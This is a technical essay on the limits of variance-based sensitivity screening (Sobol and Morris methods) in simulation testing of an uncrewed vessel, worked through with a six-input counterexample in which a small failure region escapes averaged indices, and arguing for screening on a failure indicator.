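1. Split the margin into *m* + *a*(*x*) + *b*(*z*) + *c*(*x*, *z*), where *m* is the mean, *a* and *b* are the separate effects of *x* and *z*, and *c* is their interaction. Each of the last three terms averages to zero over *x* if it contains *x*, and over *z* if it contains *z*.
2. By definition, *T* is the variance of *b* plus the variance of *c*, divided by *V*.
3. Subtract *g*(*x*, *z*₀) from *g*(*x*, *z*). The terms *m* and *a*(*x*) cancel, which leaves *b*(*z*) + *c*(*x*, *z*) − *b*(*z*₀) − *c*(*x*, *z*₀).
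4. Square this and average it over *x* and *z*. Every product of two different terms averages to zero, so only the four squares remain. The squares of *b*(*z*) and *c*(*x*, *z*), divided by *V*, make *T*. The error is therefore *T* + [*b*(*z*₀)² + the average of *c*(*x*, *z*₀)² over *x*] / *V*.
5. The part added to *T* cannot be negative, so the error is at least *T*.
6. Averaged over all values of *z*₀, the added part is also equal to *T*, so the mean error is 2*T*.
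7. A quantity that is never negative and averages *T* can reach 2*T* at most half the time. The rest of the time, the error is below 3*T*.

Sobol' and colleagues illustrated the theorem with a function that multiplies eight terms, one for each input. The fourth input had a total index of 0.010. They fixed it at each of 100 evenly spaced values, and the error averaged 0.020, as the theorem requires.

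The error depended strongly on the value at which the fourth input was fixed, though. The formula gives an error of about 0.010 at 0.25 or 0.75, and about 0.042 at 0, 0.5 or 1. The middle of the range, a natural place to fix a parameter, is therefore one of the worst choices for this function. About 18% of the possible values give an error of more than three times the index.

The theorem also covers groups of inputs. When the inputs are independent, a group's total index is at most the sum of its members' total indices. In the same test, the five weakest inputs together had an index of 0.011 and a mean error of 0.022, barely more than the fourth input alone. But twenty parameters with indices of 0.009, each below the common threshold of 0.01, could together have an index of up to 0.18 and a mean error of up to 36% of the variance.

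*Variance-based sensitivity analysis for stochastic chemical kinetics* (2013) gives the same factor of two for non-uniform inputs, provided the analyst draws the fixing value from the input's own distribution. Testers rarely do this. The team in the motorboat example fixed visibility at ten kilometres because clear weather is convenient, so their error may differ from the average over random values. They can estimate the error at their chosen value directly. According to Hart and Gremaud, this takes one extra run per sample point, far fewer runs than the screening itself.

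### From average error to missed failures

Suppose the margin in the motorboat example has a standard deviation of 30 metres across the full space, so its variance is 900 square metres. Visibility has a total index of 0.01, and fixing it causes an error of 0.02. The average squared shift in the margin is then 0.02 × 900 = 18 square metres, so a typical shift is about four metres.

Chebyshev's inequality turns this into a statement about large shifts. If fixing *z* shifts the margin by *t* or more on some share of the space, that share alone contributes at least *t*² times its size to the average squared shift. The share can therefore be at most the error times the variance, divided by *t*²:

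| Shift in the margin | Largest possible share of the space |
|---|---|
| 10 metres or more | 18% |
| 30 metres or more | 2% |
| 100 metres or more | 0.18% |

If the testers search the reduced space exhaustively and find that every combination passes by at least 30 metres, a failure at some other visibility would need a shift of more than 30 metres. Hidden failures can therefore fill at most 2% of the full space, or about 20,000 combinations on a grid of a million. To lower that limit to one combination in a million, the error would have to be 0.000001, and the total index no more than that.

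Estimating such a small index is hard. Sobol' and colleagues found that the usual formula loses accuracy on small indices, and had to modify it to get stable estimates of a first-order index of about 0.00007. The inequality also limits only the volume of the hidden failures, however small the index is, so a function whose entire shift sits in one tiny region satisfies it.

Hart and Gremaud similarly conclude that a small total index does not tightly bound the error from fixing a parameter at a particular value unless the analyst also makes assumptions about how the function behaves on sets of small probability. In failure testing, these assumptions would have to cover the rare combinations that the testers are looking for.

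Analysts can also compute the total index of the failure indicator, which is 1 when the run fails and 0 when it passes. If *p* is the failing share of the space, the indicator's variance is *p*(1 − *p*). When *z* takes a new random value, the squared change in the indicator is 1 if the verdict changes and 0 if it does not, so its average is the probability that the verdict changes. The total index is half this average divided by the variance, which gives:

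probability that the verdict changes = 2*p*(1 − *p*) × total index of the indicator

If 1% of the space fails and the index is 0.05, a new value of *z* changes the verdict in about one scenario in a thousand. Half of these changes are from pass to failure and half from failure to pass. Testers who fix *z* at a random value therefore miss, on average, a fraction (1 − *p*) × the index of all failures, or about 5% here. This directly estimates lost recall, which the index of the margin does not. But the missing 5% could be an entire failure region with its own cause.

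For functions with yes-or-no answers, computer scientists call the same probability the influence of a set of variables, as *Influence of a Set of Variables on a Boolean Function* (2021) describes. *Decision trees and influences of variables over product probability spaces* uses a stricter version that is closer to what a completeness claim needs. This version is the probability, over random settings of the other variables, that at least one value of a given variable would change the answer.

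A parameter's strict influence can differ a good deal from the probability that replacing its value with another random one changes the verdict. Suppose visibility ranges evenly from zero to ten kilometres, and in one out of every thousand settings of the other five parameters, visibility below 500 metres turns a pass into a failure. The strict influence of visibility is then 0.001, but replacing one random visibility with another changes the verdict with a probability of only about 0.0001, because only 5% of the range lies below 500 metres. If these are the only failures, visibility's total index for the failure indicator is 0.95, however small its index for the margin. Estimating the indicator's index would require a sample that contains some failures.

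### Evidence that covers every combination

*Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) defines full coverage as verifying the whole volume of the scenario space. A search with *z* fixed at *z*₀ covers a slice with no thickness, so by this measure it has verified none of that volume. To extend the result to a range of *z*, the testers need to know what can happen between *z*₀ and the other values.

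Suppose the testers can prove that the margin never changes by more than *L* (a Lipschitz constant) for each unit change in *z*, whatever the values of the other parameters. If the farthest value of *z* in the range is a distance *r* from *z*₀, then moving *z* away from *z*₀ can change the margin by at most *L* × *r*. Any combination of the other parameters that passes by more than *L* × *r* at *z*₀ therefore passes at every value of *z* in the range.

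Suppose the sensor delay ranges from zero to two seconds, and each extra second can change the closest distance by at most 12 metres. The testers fix the delay at one second and add a safety allowance of 12 metres, so they map the boundary at a margin of +12 instead of zero. Combinations of the other parameters with margins above +12 are safe at every delay in the range, and those below −12 fail at every delay. For combinations in between, the testers still have to vary the delay. If they fix several parameters this way, the allowances add up.

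A parameter can have a useful slope bound and still appear important in screening. If every extra second of delay reduced the margin by exactly 12 metres, the total index of delay would be 0.053, given the variance of 900 square metres. The 0.01 rule would therefore keep delay in the search, even though an allowance of 12 metres accounts for all of its effect. Kucherenko and Iooss prove that if the input is rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and the slope is at most *C* in size, the total index is at most *C*² / (12*V*). The converse does not hold, because a small index does not limit the slope.

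A slope bound that covers every parameter also helps with the search. *ModelGuard* (2021), a method for checking models against data while a system is running, uses the idea that one evaluation can determine the result for all nearby points. Suppose that moving all six parameters at once by a tenth of their ranges changes the margin by at most 10 metres, and smaller moves change it proportionally less. A run that passes by 20 metres then proves that there are no failures within a fifth of each range. If every run on a grid of three values per parameter passed by at least that much, 729 runs would cover the full six-dimensional space, and the testers would not need to leave out any parameters. Near the boundary between passing and failing, the margin is close to zero, so each run covers very little of the space.

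Proving the bound is the hard part. Testers can sometimes derive it from the equations of a simple controller, but for a sealed software component they would probably have to estimate it from samples. *Planning with Learned Dynamics* (2020) fits a statistical distribution of extreme values to sampled slopes and estimates its upper limit. The result holds with a certain probability, and raising that probability makes the planning more cautious. This estimate is a reasonable basis for planning, but it doesn't prove the bound, because the steepest slope may lie in a narrow region that nobody sampled.

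The margin may also have no slope bound. A vessel that chooses between passing ahead of a motorboat and passing behind it can switch after a tiny change in the sensor delay, which makes the margin jump. Aguilar Martín shows why the bound matters. If two functions obey a slope bound and differ at one point, they must also differ over a region of some minimum size around it. With the bound from the six-parameter example, if fixing *z* shifts the margin by 20 metres at one combination, the shift must exceed 10 metres over at least a millionth of the space, or a sixty-fourth of that if the combination is in a corner.

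So even a margin with a bounded slope can have a 20-metre error in a region too small to noticeably change an average. Where the output jumps, the argument gives no minimum size for that region. In Aguilar Martín's examples, a cart hits a wall and a pendulum hits a stop, and each loses its velocity instantly. If a response bends sharply without jumping, its slope is still finite and the minimum applies.

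When no slope bound is available, knowing the direction of an effect may be enough. If a longer delay can never increase the margin, the testers can fix the delay at its longest value, and any combination that passes there also passes at every shorter delay, with no allowance needed. But they have to prove that a longer delay never increases the margin at any setting of the other parameters. Even if longer delays usually reduce the margin, a late detection might occasionally lead the vessel to choose a safer manoeuvre.

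*Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways to draw formal conclusions from data. It lists this sort of directional property among structural guarantees, and puts guarantees from slope bounds and statistical guarantees in two other classes. Some statistical guarantees are "probably approximately correct", which means that with high confidence they hold except on a small share of cases, whereas a completeness claim allows no exceptions.

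The best evidence is proof that the system cannot read or respond to *z*. Suppose the vessel has radar but no camera, and the boat's colour is a scenario parameter. If engineers trace the colour through the simulator and find that it reaches neither the radar model nor anything else that affects the motion of either vessel, then *g*(*x*, *z*) = *g*(*x*, *z*₀) for every *x* and every *z*. Such a proof also rules out the zero-volume exceptions, and it takes no simulation runs.

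A proof that a parameter has no effect must also cover indirect effects. Air temperature may not be an input to the navigation software, but heat can slow the processor and lengthen the sensor delay. If the simulator leaves out that connection, temperature will have no effect in any simulated run, and a proof that is correct for the simulator will be wrong for the vessel.

### Why the derivative-based limit is still an average

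The derivative-based measures from the screening stage use slopes to put an upper limit on the total index, not on the slope itself. With inputs that are uniform between 0 and 1, the limit is ν / (π²*V*), where ν is the average squared slope with respect to *z*. This follows from Poincaré's inequality. If a function on this interval averages zero, its average square is at most 1/π² times its average squared slope. Roughly, a function cannot move far from its mean without having some slope.

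For *f* = *x*₁ + *x*₂·*x*₃, the formula gives upper limits of 0.77 for *x*₁ and 0.26 for *x*₂, whose total indices are 0.63 and 0.21. *Poincaré inequalities on intervals* (2016) looks for the tightest version of the inequality for other input distributions, because a tighter limit improves the screening. *On one dimensional weighted Poincare inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2024) generalises the inequality by weighting the squared slope according to the input's value before averaging.

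All of these still use one average to limit another. Suppose the margin drops by 60 metres as visibility crosses a strip that is 1% of its range, but only in one out of every 10,000 settings of the other parameters. The slope is very steep where this happens, but that region fills only a millionth of the space. If visibility has no other effect, the exact limit on its total index is 0.004, so the testers would leave visibility out of the search.

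In practice, an estimate from 1,000 random points would probably be even lower, because there is a 99.9% chance that all of them miss the strip. A steeper drop raises the true value of ν but also makes the sample more likely to miss the drop.

*Global sensitivity metrics from active subspaces* (Constantine and Diaz, 2015) extends the idea from single parameters to directions in the parameter space. If the margin depended only on the difference between the boat's speed and the vessel's, both speeds would matter, but raising both by the same amount would not change the margin. The method finds such directions from a matrix of averaged products of slopes. An eigenvalue of exactly zero means that the output is constant along that eigenvalue's direction, so the testers could search one fewer dimension without dropping either speed. A small eigenvalue again means only that the squared slope along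 its direction is small on average.

### Conditions on these results

The theorem on fixing error assumes independent inputs, a requirement that Sobol' and colleagues stress. Many scenario parameters are not independent. For instance, strong wind raises waves, and fog reduces both visibility and laser sensor range. When two inputs are correlated, each provides information about the other, so both may have small total indices even if the output depends heavily on the pair.

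In an example from Hart and Gremaud, the output is *x*₁ + *x*₂, and both inputs are normally distributed with the same variance. Each input's total index is 0.5 when they are uncorrelated but falls to 0.005 when their correlation is 0.99. An analyst using the 0.01 rule would then drop both inputs and lose all of the output's variation. In another of their examples, with five inputs, two inputs had individual total indices of 0.009 and 0.020 but a joint total index of 0.42.

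Analysts with correlated inputs should therefore compute the index of the whole group they intend to drop. Hart and Gremaud also advise against fixing a dropped input at its mean and suggest predicting it from the remaining inputs. *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2022) describes another approach, Shapley effects, which divide the output's variance among dependent inputs but still don't describe its worst case.

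The analyst also chooses the inputs' ranges and distributions, and both affect the results. *Computing derivative-based global sensitivity measures using polynomial chaos expansions* (Sudret and Mai, 2014) shows that the derivative-based limit grows with the square of an input's range if the average squared slope and the variance stay the same. If the testers make fog as rare in the simulation as it is at sea, failures in fog will add less to every index than if all visibilities were equally likely.

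*Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty* (2018) notes that analysts usually have limited and imprecise knowledge of the input distributions, and cites earlier work in which changing them altered the order of the indices. A follow-up, *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty* (2018), suggests giving each input a wide range, with more weight near the expected value, then checking how much the indices change when the distributions do. If an index changes a lot, fixing its parameter may cause a much larger error than the index suggests.

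Slope bounds and structural proofs do not depend on the parameters' distribution or independence, because they hold at each combination of parameter values separately. A slope bound still depends on the range, so an allowance for delays of up to two seconds does not cover a delay of three.

Each index also applies to only one output. Visibility might hardly affect the closest distance to the motorboat but determine whether the vessel detects a floating log. If the vessel must avoid both, the testers need a separate index for each requirement, and they can fix visibility only if both indices are small enough. *Derivative-based global sensitivity analysis for models with high-dimensional inputs and functional outputs* (2019) extends the theory to outputs that are curves, such as the distance to the motorboat at every moment of a run, and again finds that the average error is at most twice the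 total index. That index combines effects over the whole curve, so a brief, dangerous approach could contribute little to it.

Finally, the function *g* includes the vessel's software. An update that makes the vessel slow down in fog creates a new function, and visibility may then have a different index, a steeper slope or a new route into the controller. The testers would have to repeat the screening, and any proof that the old software did not use visibility would no longer apply.

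## How a small failure region escapes averaged measures

The theorems allow for failures despite a small total index, but they do not show how a whole screening study would go wrong. An artificial margin makes this easier to follow because every index and probability can be calculated exactly.

### A margin with one small failure region

Six inputs, *x*₁ to *x*₆, are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The performance margin is

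*g* = 0.2 + *x*₁, less 1.3 when *x*₂, *x*₃ and *x*₄ all lie in [0.40, 0.45]

The margin ranges from 0.2 to 1.2 outside that block, so every run there passes, and from −1.1 to −0.1 inside it, so every run there fails. The inputs *x*₅ and *x*₆ do not affect the margin. For the uncrewed vessel, *x*₁ might be the starting distance, and the block might be a combination of boat speed, crossing angle and sensor delay at which the software keeps switching between two manoeuvres.

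The block covers 5% of the range of each of three inputs, so the failing share of the space is 0.05³ = 0.000125, or one scenario in 8,000.

### Dilution: the exact indices are small

The variance of *x*₁ is 1/12, or 0.08333. The drop is 1.3 with probability 0.000125 and otherwise zero, so its variance is 1.3² × 0.000125 × 0.999875, or 0.00021. The two parts are independent, so the variance of the margin is their sum, 0.08354.

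*x*₂ affects the output only when *x*₃ and *x*₄ are both in the band, which has a probability of 0.0025. In those cases it contributes a variance of 1.3² × 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.080. Its average contribution is therefore 0.0002, and dividing this by the total variance gives a total index of 0.0024.

| Input | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| *x*₂, *x*₃, *x*₄ (each) | 0.000006 | 0.0024 |
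| *x*₂, *x*₃, *x*₄ (as a group) | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| *x*₅, *x*₆ | 0 | 0 |

Under the usual 0.01 cut-off, the testers would drop every input except *x*₁. Checking the dropped inputs as a group, normally a sensible precaution, would not change this decision. According to *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2024), an input with a small total index can safely be fixed at any reasonable constant. If the testers choose 0.5, the middle of the range, the margin in the reduced space is 0.2 + *x*₁, and a perfect search finds a lowest margin of 0.2 and no failures. Fixing only one of the three inputs at 0.5 would have the same result.

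The reduced model is an excellent approximation. Its average squared error is 0.0025 of the variance, almost the lowest possible for a group with this index. If the testers had happened to fix the three inputs inside the block, every run in the reduced space would have failed, and the error would have been about 20 times the variance. Randomly chosen values fall inside the block one time in 8,000, and these rare cases account for half of the theorem's average error of twice the index. Only fixing the inputs inside the block would have revealed the problem, but doing so also gives the largest average error.

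Chebyshev's inequality also applies here. Every combination in the reduced space passes by at least 0.2, so a hidden failure needs a shift of more than 0.2. The average squared shift is 0.00021, and dividing it by 0.2² limits hidden failures to 0.53% of the space. The true share is 0.0125%, which is 42 times smaller, so the bound is correct but does not exclude the failure region. Even if the testers knew that the shift was 1.3, the bound would only tighten to 0.0125%, exactly the true share.

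The other three inputs have small indices because they vary the margin only in a tiny part of the space, while *x*₁ varies it everywhere and dilutes their indices. If *x*₁ ranged from 0 to 0.01 instead of 0 to 1, the total index of *x*₂ would rise to 0.91, even though the block and the drop would not change. A stricter cut-off of 0.001 would keep all three inputs in this example, but no fixed cut-off works for every size of region, since a block with sides of 0.03 would bring their indices down to 0.0005.

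Part of the trouble is that Sobol indices measure only variance. Francom and Nachtsheim list this as a possible disadvantage, since higher moments may carry extra information. The fourth central moment, which averages the fourth power of the distance from the mean, gives more weight to rare, large drops. In the example, *x*₁ alone accounts for 99.7% of the variance but 96.4% of the fourth moment. The fourth moment is an improvement, but an analyst would still need runs that show the remaining 3.6%, and would have to notice it.

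### Missed samples: the estimates are often zero

A real study has to estimate the indices from runs, and its runs may never land in the block.

The usual four-level Morris grid never samples the failure region, because it has no level between 1/3 and 2/3. Running all 4,096 points of the six-input grid would give *x*₁ an elementary effect of 1 every time and the other five inputs an effect of 0 every time. By the standard rule, which *Equitable (d, m)-edge designs* (Fédou and Rendas, 2013) also gives, *x*₂, *x*₃ and *x*₄ would count as negligible, as would the two inputs that have no effect on the output.

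Whether another grid would do better is partly luck. An eight-level grid has a level inside the band, at 3/7 (about 0.43), but grids with 12 or 14 levels have none. Even when a grid has a level in the band, three inputs must be there together for the effect to show. On the eight-level grid, a trajectory has a 1 in 256 chance of showing the effect of *x*₂, so 50 trajectories have an 18% chance of showing it at least once.

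Some studies use much finer grids. *Modeling Microglia Activation and Inflammation-Based Neuroprotectant Strategies During Ischemic Stroke* (2020) divides each parameter's range into 100 levels and takes 200 samples for each parameter. Five of those levels would fall in the band. But the chance of seeing the effect of *x*₂ in 200 samples is only about 5%, because samples on a fine grid fall in the block roughly in proportion to its true size.

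Dropping the grid and using random values does not help much either. Suppose the analyst draws a random scenario, replaces *x*₂ with a new random value and compares the two margins. They differ only if *x*₃ and *x*₄ are both in the band (0.0025) and exactly one of the two values of *x*₂ is (2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095). The probability is 0.0002375 per pair:

| Random pairs for *x*₂ | Chance of seeing any effect |
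|---|---|
| 50 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 21% |
| 12,600 | 95% |

In the last row, screening takes 25,200 runs for *x*₂ alone. Plain random testing needs about 24,000 runs for a 95% chance of hitting the block, so screening here saves no runs over looking for the failure directly. The numbers are close because any pair of runs that shows the effect of *x*₂ contains a failing run.

A Sobol study with 1,000 pairs makes 8,000 runs, of which one fails on average. Failures tend to occur together because each hybrid scenario copies all but one of its values from another run, so there is a 55% chance that none of the 8,000 runs fails. The chance that *x*₂, *x*₃ and *x*₄ all get an estimated total index of exactly zero is higher, at 62%, because a failure in the second scenario of a pair does not enter those estimates.

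If the sample does catch one change caused by *x*₂, the estimated index is about 0.0101. This is four times the true value and just above the cut-off, so the testers would keep *x*₂ because of an overestimate. With 100,000 pairs the estimate would settle near 0.0024, and they would drop it. **More runs cure missed samples, but they do not cure dilution.**

That larger study would include 800,000 runs, about 100 of which would fail, so testers who looked at the individual verdicts would be unlikely to miss the problem. But they might well not look if they had commissioned the study only for the sensitivity indices.

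### When a large standard deviation is a useful warning

Analysts often rely on σ, the standard deviation of the elementary effects, to catch an input like *x*₂, because an effect that is usually zero and occasionally large should have a high σ even though its average may be small.

This works if the sample includes the interaction. Suppose the block lay between 0 and 0.05 on each of the three inputs. Its volume and all the exact indices would be unchanged, but the four-level grid has a level at 0, so one grid point in 64 would fall in the block. A change in *x*₂ would then alter the margin in one trajectory out of 32 on average. If that happened once in ten trajectories, *x*₂ would have a mean absolute effect of 0.195 and a σ of 0.62, which would clearly distinguish it from *x*₁, with a mean of 1 and a σ of 0.

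But ten trajectories have only a 27% chance of including such a change. In the other 73% of studies, the σ of *x*₂ is zero. The standard deviation is calculated from the same sampled effects as the mean, so it cannot reveal an interaction that none of them contains. More generally, *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020) describes the Morris method as at a disadvantage when factors interact.

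Excluding failed runs from the sensitivity calculation can also hide a failure region. In *An Open Reliability Atlas of Sensitivity and Failure Modes*, Nanini, Wiedemann and colleagues (2026) applied the Morris method to Pulse, a simulator of human physiology, to see how ventilator settings and other inputs affect a patient. They used seven inputs, four levels and 20 trajectories, and repeated the design for four severities of lung disease in a male and a female body, for a total of 1,280 runs. A classifier flagged runs that crashed, gave implausible values or never settled, and the sensitivity calculation used only pairs in which both runs were unflagged.

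In three of the eight combinations of disease and body, this left no usable pair for the inspired oxygen fraction, so that input had no sensitivity value. When Nanini and colleagues readmitted the runs excluded only because they had not settled, oxygen fraction had the largest effect on blood oxygen in all three. They had reported the values as missing, but an analyst who read them as zeros would have dropped the most important input. Nine other entries among the leading inputs were calculated from a single pair, which makes σ zero regardless of how the simulator behaves.

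Similarly, if the simulator crashed in the block and returned no margin, and the analyst discarded crashed runs, *x*₂ would have no measured effect even in a study that sampled the block many times.

Nanini and colleagues also repeated one combination with a new random sample of the same size. The most influential input stayed the same for all six outputs, but the number of runs in which the solver failed rose from 4 to 7 out of 160. A stable ranking is therefore poor evidence that the sample has captured the failures. They used each run both to measure sensitivity and to record where the simulator failed, which is better than relying on the ranking.

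### Changes that would let screening work

The example was chosen to make *x*₂ hard to detect, and fairly modest changes make it easier. The table compares six of these changes. The last column assumes 50 random pairs.

| Version | Failing share | Total index of *x*₂ | Chance of seeing an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0125% | 0.0024 | 1.2% |
| Block 0.10 wide | 0.1% | 0.018 | 9% |
| Block 0.20 wide | 0.8% | 0.11 | 47% |
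| Drop of 5 instead of 1.3 | 0.0125% | 0.034 | 1.2% |
| Shallow dip around the block | 0.0125% | 0.0041 | over 99.9% |
| Drop builds up gradually | 1.0% | 0.074 | over 99.9% |
| Visible effects elsewhere | 0.0125% | 0.012 | 100% |

Widening the block around the same centre helps with both problems, but not equally. At a width of 0.10, the exact index is above the cut-off, but 50 pairs would still usually show no effect. At 0.20, the block reaches 1/3, one of the levels in the four-level grid, and 50 Morris trajectories would have an 80% chance of showing the effect of *x*₂.

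A deeper drop raises the exact index but doesn't make samples any more likely to land in the block. Testers have some control over the drop's depth because they choose how to score a failure. In the motorboat example, even a direct collision scores only −50. A large extra penalty for collisions would reduce the dilution, but only in studies whose samples include a collision.

A shallow dip around the block has the opposite effect. The margin starts to fall 0.2 away from the block on each side and is up to 0.2 lower near its edge, but never becomes negative there. About one pair in seven now shows some effect of *x*₂, but the effects are small and the exact index stays below 0.01. Testers who drop only inputs with no measured effect would keep *x*₂, while those who use the cut-off would still drop it.

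**A gradual drop** has the same surrounding slope but lowers the margin by the full 1.3. Some scenarios on the slope then fail as well, so the failing share grows to about 1% and *x*₂ stands out in both columns.

With **visible effects elsewhere**, each of *x*₂, *x*₃ and *x*₄ also changes the margin by 0.1 across its range, whatever the values of the others. This effect appears in every pair, even on the four-level grid. The testers therefore keep all three inputs, though for a reason unrelated to the failure, and the later search has a chance to find the block. All three inputs need such an effect, because if only *x*₂ had one, the testers would keep *x*₂, fix *x*₃ and *x*₄ at 0.5 and lose every failure as before.

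### The reply from smoothness and few active inputs

A defender of screening can fairly object that functions like this one don't arise in practice. Physical systems usually respond smoothly, and a few inputs usually dominate.

Woods and Lewis report that factor sparsity is widely observed, meaning that only a small proportion of inputs have a substantial influence. They also cite substantial evidence from physical experiments for effect hierarchy, the principle that single-input effects and two-way interactions are more likely to matter than higher-order ones. In the Pulse study, the top three inputs accounted for a median of 93% of the summed sensitivity.

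Two lines of theory suggest why. *Information geometry of multiparameter models* (Quinn, Abbott and colleagues, 2021) reviews models from physics, biology and engineering in which many combinations of parameters can vary enormously with little effect on the predictions. It shows that, for a widely used class of models, this happens because the predictions change smoothly with control variables such as time, which forces the set of possible predictions to be long in a few directions and very thin in the rest.

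Constantine, del Rosario and Iaccarino (2016), in *Many physical laws are ridge functions*, start from the fact that a physical law cannot depend on whether lengths are in metres or feet, so its inputs must appear in certain combinations. Their example is the speed of a fluid in a pipe, which depends on density, viscosity, diameter, wall roughness and pressure gradient. Three combinations of the logarithms of these five inputs determine the speed in turbulent flow, and one does in smooth, laminar flow. This reduction is exact at every point, so searching the combinations instead of the separate inputs would not hide any failures.

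Neither result, however, justifies fixing individual inputs. The important directions in Quinn and colleagues' models need not line up with single parameters. In the pipe, the reduction comes from combining inputs rather than discarding them. This reduction is also hard to apply to a controller. If the vessel's software contains fixed thresholds of 50 metres and two seconds, those constants have units too and must be added to the inputs, which can cancel the whole reduction.

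Sparsity and hierarchy do not rule out the original example either, because it satisfies both. One input, acting alone, accounts for 99.7% of the variance. Strong effect heredity would protect the testers, because the interacting inputs would then also have effects of their own, as in the last version in the table. But evidence from industrial experiments suggests that this condition can fail. Failure records are needed to find out how often real failures require three conditions at once.

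Smoothness is the stronger part of the reply, but only with a limit on the slope. Without one, it excludes very little, since a smooth dip can be as narrow as the original block. Suppose the margin can change at a rate of at most 6.5 per full range of any one input. A drop of 1.3 then needs at least 0.2 of the range, which rules out the block and makes the gradual version the sort of failure to expect. Screening would very probably detect that version. But a drop of 0.25 needs only about 0.04 of the range, and it is enough to cause failures where *x*₁ is below 0.05.

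Many tested systems do not have such a limit. *Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling* (2022) covers systems whose performance jumps or is only a success or a failure, and reports that most of the usual reliability methods fail entirely when the result is only a success or a failure. The underwater vehicle that Mullins and colleagues simulated is a similar case. Quinn and colleagues note that models whose time scales diverge typically violate the smoothness that the Quinn argument needs.

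A simulator can fail in a narrow range of an input even when it processes that input through smooth curves. The Pulse simulator uses four such curves to convert the severity of lung disease, on a scale from 0 to 1, into physical changes. In 200 runs that varied only severity and the patient's sex, Nanini and colleagues found 33 solver failures, all at severities between 0.879 and 0.946. The failures were in the simulator's arithmetic, not in the simulated patient or ventilator, and severity was not one of the screened inputs. The team already knew of most of this failure band and had set its severe scenario just above it, at 0.95. If they had instead added severity to the four-level grid, no run would have fallen in the band.

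## Screening on the failure event instead of average performance

In the six-input counterexample, the inputs that cause every failure have tiny indices because nearly all of the variation in the margin occurs among passing runs. Safety and reliability researchers deal with this by replacing the margin with a failure indicator (1 for a failing run, 0 for a passing one) and looking for the inputs that change it. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss, 2021) illustrates the difference with a river behind a dyke. The usual analysis identifies inputs that influence the water level, while a failure-targeted one identifies inputs that influence whether there is a flood.

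### Whether a failure occurs, and how bad it is

Raguet and Marrel (2018) distinguish target from conditional sensitivity analysis in *Target and Conditional Sensitivity Analysis with Emphasis on Dependence Measures*. Target sensitivity analysis measures how much an input influences whether the output is critical, across the whole input space. Conditional sensitivity analysis measures how much the input influences the output among the critical runs only.

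In their example, the output is the smaller of *N*, which follows a standard normal distribution, and *U*, which is uniform between 0 and 1. The output is critical when it is in its top tenth, above about 0.62. Across all runs, *N* matters far more, because it is often well below zero and then sets the output. *N* also matters more for whether the output exceeds 0.62, but by a smaller margin (the first-order indices of the event work out at 0.31 and 0.18), because how far *N* falls below 0.62 no longer makes a difference. Among the critical runs, *U* matters more, because it is between 0.62 and 1 while *N* has no upper limit, so *U* is usually the smaller of the two.

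The two analyses give opposite results for the counterexample. Every run inside the block fails whatever the value of *x*₁, so the target analysis finds that *x*₁ has no influence on whether a failure occurs. But the margin inside the block is *x*₁ − 1.1, so in the conditional analysis *x*₁ accounts for all the variation among failing runs, and *x*₂, *x*₃ and *x*₄ account for none. An analyst who screened the margin among only the failing runs would drop the three inputs that caused the failures. Testers need the target analysis to decide which inputs to hold constant. The conditional analysis is more useful later, for finding the worst failures.

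### Comparing failing and passing runs

The oldest targeted method needs only a set of random runs. Raguet and Marrel trace it to a 1980 paper by Spear and Hornberger, who wanted it for environmental models. It is usually called regional sensitivity analysis, and it works like this:

1. Run scenarios drawn at random from the full space.
2. Sort them into failing and passing runs.
3. For one input and any value *v*, find the share of failing runs in which the input is at most *v*, and the same share of passing runs.
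4. Take the largest gap between the two shares over all values of *v*.
5. Repeat for the other inputs.

In the counterexample, *x*₂ is between 0.40 and 0.45 in every failing run but spread almost evenly over its range in passing runs. At *v* = 0.45, the share of runs with *x*₂ no greater than *v* is 100% for failing runs and about 45% for passing runs, so the gap is 0.55. For *x*₁, *x*₅ and *x*₆, the gap is zero apart from sampling error. Six failing runs are enough to make a gap of 0.55 statistically significant at the 5% level, but random sampling takes 48,000 runs on average to produce six failures.

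Spear and Hornberger recognised that the method has difficulty with rare failures and with interacting inputs. The second difficulty can be severe. Suppose two of the inputs are the times at which the vessel and the motorboat reach the crossing point, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the boats collide, failing the run, when these times differ by less than 0.01. Failures then happen at early, middle and late arrival times alike, so the largest gap for either input is about 0.0025. An analyst would probably drop both inputs, although together they determine whether a run fails.

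Comparing the two arrival times jointly would reveal the pattern, because the two are nearly equal in every failing run. Raguet and Marrel point out that the comparison extends to groups of inputs. But six inputs form 15 pairs and 20 triples, and the analyst doesn't know in advance which to examine.

### Sobol indices of the failure indicator

Total indices pick up such interactions without a search through the groups. Each arrival time has a total index of almost exactly 1 for the failure indicator. For the counterexample, the indices are:

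| Input | Total index of the margin | First-order index of the indicator | Total index of the indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ | 0.997 | 0 | 0 |
| *x*₂, *x*₃, *x*₄ (each) | 0.0024 | 0.0024 | 0.95 |
| *x*₅, *x*₆ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The testers need the last column. Using it, they would keep *x*₂, *x*₃ and *x*₄ and fix the rest without losing any failures. Targeting removes the dilution because variation among passing runs no longer counts.

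Testers who relied on the indicator's first-order indices would still drop every parameter. Knowing that *x*₂ is in its band raises the probability of failure from 1 in 8,000 to 1 in 400, but the run will still almost certainly pass. About 86% of the indicator's variance comes from the three-way interaction, which first-order indices leave out.

This does not happen only with artificial blocks, because turning a margin into a verdict creates interactions of its own. Il Idrissi and colleagues show this with the sum of three independent standard normal inputs, where the system fails if the sum exceeds a threshold. Each input explains a third of the variance of the sum, and nothing interacts. When they raised the threshold so that failures became rare, the three-way interaction in the indicator grew. Calculating the indices at three thresholds shows by how much:

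| Failure probability | First-order index of each input | Total index of each input | Three-way interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| 2.3% | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| 0.13% | 0.02 | 0.86 | 0.63 |

Rare failures usually require several high inputs at once, whereas one is often enough when failure is common. First-order screening therefore gets worse as failures get rarer, even for the simplest possible margin.

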